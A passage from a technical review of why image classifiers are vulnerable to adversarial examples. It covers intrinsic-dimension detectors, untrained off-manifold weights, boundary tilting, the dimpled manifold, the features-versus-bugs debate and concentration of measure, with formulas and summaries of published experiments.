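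Attacks designed to evade the detectors succeeded up to 72% of the time against local dimension and 16% of the time against the learned measure. The 16% figure is weak evidence that the learned measure is secure, because Mao and colleagues had to approximate the gradient when they attacked their own detector, and Ma's failed attack had given a similarly reassuring result.

### Are inputs with a high local dimension easier to attack?

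Other theoretical work considers the local dimension at the original input, before any attack. In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) studied a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example. They proved that as the local dimension rises, an attacker can change the input less and less and still make a more distant example the nearest one.

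One of these researchers later published a shorter proof, in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers* (Furon, 2020). If the number of neighbours grows as $r^{\ell}$, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows as $k^{1/\ell}$. Moving a point from rank $k_x$ to rank $k_t$ in an input's list of neighbours therefore means covering about

$$1 - \left(\frac{k_t}{k_x}\right)^{1/\ell}$$

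of the distance between the point and the input. Bringing the hundredth neighbour into first place takes 90% of the distance when the dimension is 2, 21% when it is 20, and 4.5% when it is 100. The condition that Amsaleg and colleagues proved is looser, and guarantees success at about 10% when the dimension is 100.

The result explains how dimension can make a nearest-neighbour classifier fragile, but it doesn't fully account for the fragility of neural networks. Photographs of a single class have an estimated dimension of about 20. The average L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is about 19 by Yousefzadeh's figures, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Even if the hundredth neighbour were only a quarter as far away, covering 21% of the distance would take a change of about 1, but ordinary networks misclassify nearly every image after a well-chosen change of 0.25. The theorem also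 doesn't cover the local dimension at the point where the attack ends, so it gives no reason to expect Ma's detector to work.

### Speech, prompts and gradients

Recent studies have applied dimension estimates to other kinds of model. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared attacks on two speech models with ordinary noise of the same strength. Both raised the local dimension. In one model, a second voice at a tenth of the main speaker's amplitude raised it by 2.74, while two attacks of equal strength raised it by 2.70 and 1.43. The ranking depends on how many neighbours the estimate uses, which the researchers had chosen separately for each condition. When they fixed the number at 50 and compared the loudest and faintest disturbances, the attacks ranked above every kind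 of noise.

They warn that a raised local dimension "should not be treated as uniquely adversarial". Detectors that used all 12 layers still separated attacks from noise, with AUCs between 0.78 and 1.00, so the pattern across layers seems more informative than a high value alone. The differences were clearest in the early layers, whereas Ma and colleagues had found them in the last ones. Each detector was tested on the same kind and strength of attack it had trained on, and none was tested on an attack designed to evade it.

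Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the dimension at each layer of a language model to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*). The dimension also rose when they shuffled the words of a prompt, and it closely followed how unpredictable the text was to the model. It therefore responds to unusual text in general.

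In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) took each image and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The gradients from adversarial images had a lower dimension than those from normal ones, the reverse of the difference described above. Their detector caught at least 92.7% of the adversarial images from each of five attacks on CIFAR-10, and at least 85.4% on higher-resolution photographs from the COCO collection.

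The published procedure, however, needs each image's correct label to compute the loss, and a user who had that label would not need the classifier. In the last layer, the gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, multiplied by the layer's inputs. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one, so the correct label largely reveals whether the network has made a mistake. The detector also accepts only values between the 10th and 90th percentiles for normal images, so it should reject about a fifth of them. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

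## Why does training leave some directions unconstrained?

Training adjusts a network's weights only along directions in which the training images vary, and only weakly where they vary little. A network can therefore classify photographs well while its response to changes in the other directions, called off-manifold changes, remains largely accidental. This is one of several current explanations of adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside near-linear behaviour and non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

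### Weights that training never changes

The effect is easiest to see when every training input lies in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ rectified linear units and a single output, $N(x) = \sum_i u_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$, where $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The sign of $N$ gives the label $y$, which is +1 or −1. Let $\eta$ be the step size and $v$ any direction perpendicular to the subspace, so that $v \cdot x = 0$ for every training input. Then

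$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \big[\,L'(yN(x))\; y\; u_i\; \sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\,\big]\; x,$$

$$v \cdot (w_i - \eta \nabla_{w_i} L) = v \cdot w_i.$$

The bracket in the first line is a single number, so each step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input, which lies in the subspace. The components of $w_i$ outside the subspace therefore keep the random values they had before training. These components don't affect the scores on a test set from the same subspace, so they can't be detected with it.

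Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that these leftover weights make the output sensitive to changes perpendicular to the data. They trained only the first layer and kept each output weight $u_i$ at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. For any input $x_0$ in the subspace, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$,

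$$\big\|\Pi_\perp \nabla_x N(x_0)\big\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

$\Pi_\perp$ keeps only the part of the gradient outside the subspace, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ is the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and $k$ is the number of hidden neurons active at $x_0$. The initial weights have variance $1/d$, so the part of each neuron's weight vector outside the subspace has a squared length of about $\ell/d$. Adding $k$ such independent random vectors, each multiplied by $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$, gives a squared length of about $k\ell/(md)$, and the theorem guarantees half of that.

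Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images. If the images lay entirely within those 216 dimensions, $\ell$ would be 2,856, and with half the neurons active the bound would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 2856}{2 \times 3072}} \approx 0.48.$$

The matching upper bound is 0.96. A change of length 1 perpendicular to the data would therefore move the output by roughly 0.5 to 1, if the slope stayed constant.

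This slope is too gentle to explain how fragile real classifiers are. An output of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence, and at a steady slope of 0.96, an attacker would need a change of length 5.2 to bring that output to zero. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks misclassify nearly every image after a well-chosen change of length 0.25. The comparison is rough because engineers often rescale pixel values in a way that makes the effective slope about four times steeper, and a deeper network can amplify a change from layer to layer.

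### One direction for every image

A steep gradient doesn't guarantee a wrong label, because the slope may change before the input reaches the boundary. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation explicitly. Writing $\hat w_i$ for the leftover part of neuron $i$'s weights and $y_0$ for the current label, they moved the input along

$$z \;\propto\; y_0 \Big(\sum_{u_i < 0} \hat w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i > 0} \hat w_i\Big).$$

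If the label is positive, this raises the input to every neuron that lowers the output and reduces the input to every neuron that raises it. The construction works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so adding one neuron's leftover weights to the perturbation hardly affects the others. The label flips at a length of at most

$$\|z\| \;\le\; 8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

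where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that push against the current label. The probability is at least $1 - 5(me^{-\ell/16} + d^{-1/2})$, or about 91% for 3,072 inputs.

Only the sign and length of $z$ depend on the image. It is a universal perturbation in the sense that one direction flips the classification of every positive input and the opposite direction flips that of every negative input.

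The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which limits the width of the network. In the CIFAR-10 example, a network with eight hidden neurons needs 2,730 dimensions outside the subspace, and one with nine needs 3,181. Only 2,856 are available, so the theorem covers at most eight neurons, whereas practical networks have hundreds in a layer. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their proof and do not remove it, but the gradient bound has no such condition.

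Even with eight neurons, the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for images the size of CIFAR-10's. If two of the neurons are active and push against the label, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 47 times the output. For an output of 1, that is close to the greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images, which is about 55 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The actual distance may be much shorter. The theorem does show that ordinary training can produce a universal perturbation even when no pattern in the data accounts for it.

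### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

If leftover initial weights cause the problem, starting with smaller weights should help. In Melamed and colleagues' theory, the upper bound on the gradient perpendicular to the data is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights. For 3,072 inputs, making the initial weights 78 times smaller than usual would limit that gradient to 0.018.

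L2 regularisation, closely related to weight decay, adds $\frac{1}{2}\lambda \|w\|^2$ to the loss. This multiplies the leftover weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ at every training step, and the data provide no gradient to counteract this shrinkage. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and $\lambda$ = 0.0005, they would shrink by a factor of 78 after about 87,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on seven points along a line in a plane and on a grid of 25 points in three-dimensional space. With ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the points. Smaller initial weights or L2 regularisation moved it much farther away in the perpendicular direction, and a five-layer network trained on the seven points behaved similarly. They also projected MNIST digits onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on the projected digits, and attacked them. Smaller initial first-layer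 weights made these networks more resistant to perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

The projection made the digits fit the theory exactly. Engineers commonly use weight decay when training networks on ordinary photographs, and those networks are still fragile, so leftover initial weights cannot be the whole explanation. Weight decay may also do harm. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined vision transformers, another type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. It suggests that regularisation can squeeze a network's internal representation into fewer dimensions, making the directions for different features overlap more, which an attacker can exploit. This overlap arises in trained representations, so it could occur in the same network as leftover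 initial weights.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the leftover-weight effect disappears if training runs to convergence. Under certain conditions, continued training turns each neuron's weights towards a weighted sum of training inputs, which has no component outside the data subspace. This is consistent with the derivation above, because the leftover weights stay the same while the trained ones grow without limit, and so does the output an attacker has to overcome.

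However, the growth is very slow because the gradient of the loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-N}$. Raising an output from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. Haldar and colleagues accept that the effect matters in practice, where training is finite, but do not consider it the main cause.

In their own theory, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset outside the low-dimensional manifold that holds most of the variation. The offsets help to separate the training data, so even a network trained to convergence learns to use them. The theory predicts that the L-infinity change an attacker needs shrinks towards zero as more dimensions are added around the same low-dimensional data. In simulations of this kind, small initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which makes sense because the data themselves train the off-manifold weights.

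Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which creates dimensions in which the images never vary. A border three pixels wide raises the number of dimensions from 784 to 1,156. The L2 change needed to fool a convolutional network shrank as the border widened, then levelled off. In another experiment, they trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. As resolution increased, the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks, although one estimate of the images' local dimension rose only from 21 to 23.

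The resolution experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unused dimensions. A fixed L-infinity budget allows a total L2 change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64, so greater vulnerability would also follow from the linear argument. But higher resolution doesn't always make a linear classifier more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at 28 pixels and 31 at 200, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

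### Directions that training learns slowly

Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training changes the weights at least a little along most directions. By Melamed's figures for CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. On average, each of these minor directions has about 250 times less variance than one of the main ones. Whether training constrains them then depends on how quickly it adjusts the weights along them.

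Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that training learns low-variance directions too slowly, which matters when the classes overlap along the high-variance ones. In their example of telling birds from insects, wing length varies widely and separates most cases, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak distinguishes these remaining cases but adds little variance. A classifier that has learned to use wing length but has barely begun to use beaks can classify every training example correctly while its boundary runs very close to some of them.

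The slowness comes from using one step size for all directions. For a linear classifier, the loss curves in proportion to the variance of the data, $\sigma_\parallel^2$ along the manifold and $\sigma_\perp^2$ off it. Gradient descent becomes unstable unless its step size is at most about $1/\sigma_\parallel^2$. In an idealised quadratic loss, each step then multiplies the remaining error in an off-manifold weight by

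$$1 - \frac{\sigma_\perp^2}{\sigma_\parallel^2}.$$

With a variance ratio of 250, halving the off-manifold error takes about 173 steps, while the error along the manifold vanishes almost at once. Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed off the manifold grows as $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$ for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. They also proved that the loss falls quickly to a threshold set by the overlap between the classes, then slowly below it. An engineer who sees a small loss may therefore stop training before the network has learned the off-manifold weights.

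The theory predicts that robustness should keep improving long after test accuracy has stopped rising. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Some runs used Adam, a standard optimiser, and others added an estimate of the loss's curvature, which allows longer steps in flat directions. The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, but accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks kept rising, and it rose faster with the curvature estimate. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it reached about 40% on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues had measured 3.5% for an ordinarily trained network. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Adam for 4,000 epochs reached about 60% at a limit of 8/255, higher than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues cite for an adversarially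 trained one.

These figures need a stronger test, because the main experiments relied on projected gradient descent alone. The gradient this attack follows is proportional to the probability of the wrong classes. Long training at near-zero loss keeps widening the gap between logits. Once the correct class's logit leads by about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The networks might therefore have become harder to attack with this method without becoming more robust. Testing them with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, would help to show whether their robustness improved.

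Networks with batch normalisation, a component that rescales the signals inside a network, showed no improvement, so longer training would not help the many image classifiers that use it. Haldar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the different kind of boundary that such networks approach as training converges.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin had already linked adversarial examples to directions of low variance in 2016, with a geometric argument about linear classifiers. Their reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line joining them. Now tilt the boundary about this midpoint by an angle $\delta$. If the two averages are a distance $D$ apart, each is at a distance of

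$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta$$

from the tilted boundary. As $\delta$ approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to both averages.

Such a tilt would normally ruin the classifier, but if the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the images hardly vary, almost every image stays on its original side. The values in the table come from Tanay and Griffin's formula, applied to normally distributed data with a million times less variance in the tilt direction than in the direction between the averages.

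| Tilt | Distance from each average to the boundary | Images whose label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% of the original | 0% |
| 60° | 50% | 0.06% |
| 81° | 16% | 0.2% |
| 89° | 1.7% | 1.8% |

The argument proves that accurate but fragile linear classifiers exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. To see when training does, Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, to separate 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation than that, the classifier overfitted the training digits by tilting along directions of low variance, and the adversarial changes began to look like random noise. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks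 overfit in a similar, nonlinear way.

Regularisation prevented the tilt only when it acted directly on pixel values. Tanay and Griffin also whitened the data before training, rescaling it so that every direction had equal variance. The regularised classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but its boundary was tilted by almost exactly 90 degrees, and changes of about $10^{-18}$ could flip its labels. This may help explain why weight decay doesn't make deep networks robust, since most of their weights act on internal features rather than pixels.

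Tanay and Griffin blame overfitting, whereas *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* blames unfinished training, so they make conflicting predictions about long training. When the classes are separable, an unregularised linear classifier trained with logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Haldar and colleagues expect that boundary to be robust. But in one artificial problem, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with static, and the widest-margin boundary was tilted by 87 degrees. It kept the greatest distance from the hardest training examples but ran close to all the others. A few ambiguous or mislabelled images can make even the widest available margin narrow, and the boundary is then not robust.

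### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extended the geometric picture to deep networks. Natural images can be pictured as a horizontal sheet inside a room, with cats and dogs scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues propose that the decision boundary is closer to a second sheet lying almost flat against the first than to a vertical wall winding between the two groups. In their model, shallow dimples take this second sheet just below the cats and just above the dogs. The shortest way to change a cat's label is then to move the image slightly downwards, off the image sheet, rather than sideways towards the dogs.

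The dimpled manifold model divides training into two phases. In the first, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the second, which is slower, the boundary forms dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep change in the score perpendicular to the manifold makes this easier, because shallow dimples are then enough to fit the labels, but it also allows a tiny perturbation to cross the boundary.

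Small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane showed both phases clearly. Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50 during training. It fell over the first few epochs and then fluctuated with no further decline, although it was already small before training began. This fits the account, but distance alone doesn't show whether the boundary runs alongside the manifold or cuts across it nearby.

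They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate which directions lie along the manifold at each image. When they split adversarial perturbations into off-manifold and on-manifold parts, the off-manifold part was almost enough to change the label by itself, while the on-manifold part barely affected the logits. Attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks, but attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes. The on-manifold changes were often meaningful to a person, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

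The reviewer Yannic Kilcher disagreed with this account in a video the same month and published code for a replication, according to Let's Play Index. One weakness of the account is that almost any perturbation is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) notes that this is true even of random noise, with high probability.

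The attack distances have a similar problem. Suppose the manifold has a tenth as many dimensions as the input space. Under the law for random subspaces that Fawzi and colleagues derived, an attacker confined to a random subspace of that size needs a change about 3.2 times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. An attacker confined to the other nine tenths of the dimensions needs a change only about 5% longer. Shamir and colleagues describe this same pattern, so their result supports the dimpled-manifold account only if on-manifold attacks need even longer changes than this baseline. The fact that on-manifold changes look meaningful is also weak evidence, because images look natural along the autoencoder's directions, so most changes along them would look meaningful.

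The picture of a sheet in a room is also incomplete because it has only one perpendicular direction. A CIFAR-10 image has thousands, and the account doesn't predict which of them the network will be sensitive to. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) provides evidence that only a few matter, at least for MNIST. It identifies seven directions, out of 784, from the network itself. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation along these seven eliminated about two thirds of its effect, while doing the same for seven random directions made almost no difference. Hundreds of directions in MNIST have little or no variance, so low variance alone cannot make a direction one of the seven.

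## Are adversarial directions useful features or by-products of high dimension?

The evidence supports parts of both answers, and a third about how networks store information. On the feature account, attackers alter faint patterns that predict the label, so adversarial directions should carry information about natural images. On the geometric account, errors lie close to nearly every point in a high-dimensional space, so vulnerability should depend on the number of dimensions and the error rate. On the superposition account, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and attackers exploit the overlap between those features. Vulnerability should then grow as the features become more crowded.

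### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

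A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In one class $x_1$ averages +1 and in the other −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The averages for $x_2$ are +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ is right 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + 200x_2$ and is right 98.7% of the time. A typical image from the positive class scores 5, but lowering $x_2$ by 0.04 reduces the score to −3 and changes the predicted class. A classifier that ignored $x_2$ would resist this attack but would be right only 84% of the time.

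This is a simple case of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. The classifier is fragile because it has fully learned a low-variance direction, not because of overfitting or unfinished training. Haldar and colleagues, by contrast, expected robustness to improve once a network had fully learned the low-variance directions.

### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled each image with its target class, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

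In one version, the target labels were random, so the visible content of an image gave almost no information about its new label. In the other, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. All cats might be labeled as deer, for example. A network that learned only from the visible content in that second version would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

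| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues | ImageNet with fewer, broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The perturbations therefore contain information that helps to classify ordinary photographs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that some of this information could be faint traces of robust features. Goh found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels. Such traces are a less likely explanation for the last row, where a faint trace of the target class would have to outweigh the full visible content of another class.

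### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one classifier and no property of the data. To make them, an attacker fools one network while keeping other networks, trained in the same way from different random seeds, on the correct answer. In the version that Crawford and colleagues used, the attack minimises

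$$L\big(f_0(x),\, t\big) + L\big(\tilde f(x),\, y\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the network under attack, $\tilde f$ the average of the others, $t$ the target class and $y$ the correct one. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, accuracy was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so the disagreement is about how common they are.

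Crawford and colleagues estimated this by attacking a CIFAR-10 network and measuring how much each successful attack changed the average output of four other networks. They divided that change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the original and target classes. A value near 1 means the other networks respond as if the image showed the target class. A value near 0 suggests a flaw, which they call an adversarial bug, in the attacked network alone. The table gives the share of successful attacks with values below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

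| Budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Bugs, ordinary training | Bugs, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack also affected the other networks. The high shares of apparent bugs at small budgets are harder to interpret. An attack that alters a shared feature only halfway might fool one network and leave the others' probabilities almost unchanged, because softmax probabilities hardly change while one logit is much larger than the rest. Some of the apparent bugs could be such attacks, and Crawford and colleagues think the two types probably form a continuum.

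There is better evidence that bugs and features differ. When ordinary adversarial images were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Among images made to fool only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the original label. Sharpness-aware training also reduced the share of bugs without making the shared features harder to alter. The average L2 change needed to alter those features was 0.38 with or without this training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. If bugs and features were the same weakness, one would expect sharpness-aware training to affect both.

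### Classification and attack along the same directions

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, derived directions from the network's decision boundaries instead of from adversarial perturbations. For each class, they averaged the boundary's curvature over many images and found the directions in which it curves most. Moving an image along one of these directions raised or lowered the score for that class in much the same way whatever the image showed. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog.

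Jetley and colleagues then projected images onto selected directions, discarding everything else. In many cases, a relatively small number of strongly curved directions was enough for the network to reach most of its usual accuracy, while the flattest directions were much less useful. Standard attacks also concentrated their changes in the directions most important for classification. When the researchers confined an attack to directions that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger changes to succeed.

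These results are evidence against untrained off-manifold weights as the main cause, because such weights should make a network easy to attack along directions that play no part in classifying natural images. Jetley and colleagues selected directions that strongly affect the scores, so we would expect attacks to use them too. It is more informative that the network's accuracy on natural images depends on the same directions.

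If adversarial directions are useful features, removing them should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again before passing them to a network. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the original attacks changed the label on 41.65% of images, down from 100%. Making the perturbations ten times as strong raised this share to 88.30%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm. An attack designed to account for the shrinking step worked as well as before.

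### Why errors can be close to every point

The geometric account relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. Formally, let $A_\varepsilon$ be the set of points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a set $A$, and let $\mu$ be the probability distribution. The concentration function is

$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\},$$

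the largest share of the probability that can lie farther than $\varepsilon$ from such a set. On a high-dimensional sphere it falls very quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses the geometry of high-dimensional spheres to explain why typical points can lie close to classification errors. Nearly all the surface of such a sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Suppose a classifier's errors form a cap around the north pole. To contain even 1% of the surface, the cap must extend almost to the equator, so a typical point is close to an error. Any other arrangement of errors with the same total area would bring them even closer on average.

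The table gives the approximate distance from a typical point to the nearest error in this best case, for a sphere of radius 1. In high dimensions, this distance follows from the standard deviation of each coordinate of a random point, which is about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

| Dimensions ($d$) | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

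In high dimensions, cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. They estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and searched for nearby errors with projected gradient descent, keeping the search on the sphere. The errors they found therefore lay on the data manifold, unlike those in the dimpled-manifold account. A standard test can miss such errors entirely. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that one of the trained networks made no mistakes on 20 million samples.

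The argument shows where any errors must lie, but not why a network makes them. High dimension alone doesn't make this task fragile. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors on the two spheres, and fooling it takes a change of 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that can also learn, from a modest amount of data, a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack. The method uses the distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the inner sphere and one on the outer sphere are about 1.64 apart.

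Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, analysed a model in which even the best classifier is fragile. Two classes fill balls of radius 1 whose centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. If the points spread evenly through the balls, the classifier's accuracy in $n$ dimensions is at least

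$$1-\tfrac12\,(1-\epsilon^2)^{n/2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 3{,}072$, this is 98.9%, although the centres are only 0.1 apart. An attacker can fool the classifier on at least 98.9% of points with a change of length 0.1. Random noise is far less effective. In the 196,608 dimensions of a 256-by-256 colour image, noise of length up to 2.5 would cause an error on at most about two points in a billion.

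Sutton and colleagues found the same contrast in 45 networks, each trained on two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Random changes ten times as long as the smallest successful attack usually left the label unchanged. This agrees with the law Fawzi and colleagues derived, which predicts that noise would have to be roughly 55 times as long as that attack to change the label.

In Sutton's model, the adversarial direction runs between the two class centres and is the only direction that separates the classes. It is a non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues use the term. The geometric and feature accounts can therefore both be true of the same classifier.

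### Higher resolution and vulnerability

Whether the geometric theorems apply to photographs depends on how photographs are distributed. Many of the proofs assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real classes occupy tiny volumes instead. They fitted a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96.

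One well-known theorem then guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about $\lambda/\pi$. For the seeds at 32 pixels, this threshold is 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its range. Actual attacks on the same dataset at higher resolutions needed less than 0.001, so the theorem doesn't explain them. However, small class volumes don't guarantee robustness, since the classes must also be far enough apart.

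Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues next tested the effect of dimension directly. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed and 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, which the networks had to match to the generator that made them. They reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained 192 networks, each at a single resolution, using four architectures with either no defence or one of three defences. The table shows the size of change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The values are calculated from the published mean squared changes, and a step is 1/255 of the pixel range.

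| Task | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for image generators, so the perturbations became fainter. Their total L2 length still grew, because an image with 400 pixels per side has 39 times as many values as one with 64. These results lie between two cases. The mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the L2 distance to the decision boundary had stayed the same, and would not have fallen at all if the networks had ignored the extra detail. Tanay and Griffin found something close to the second case for a linear classifier on enlarged digits.

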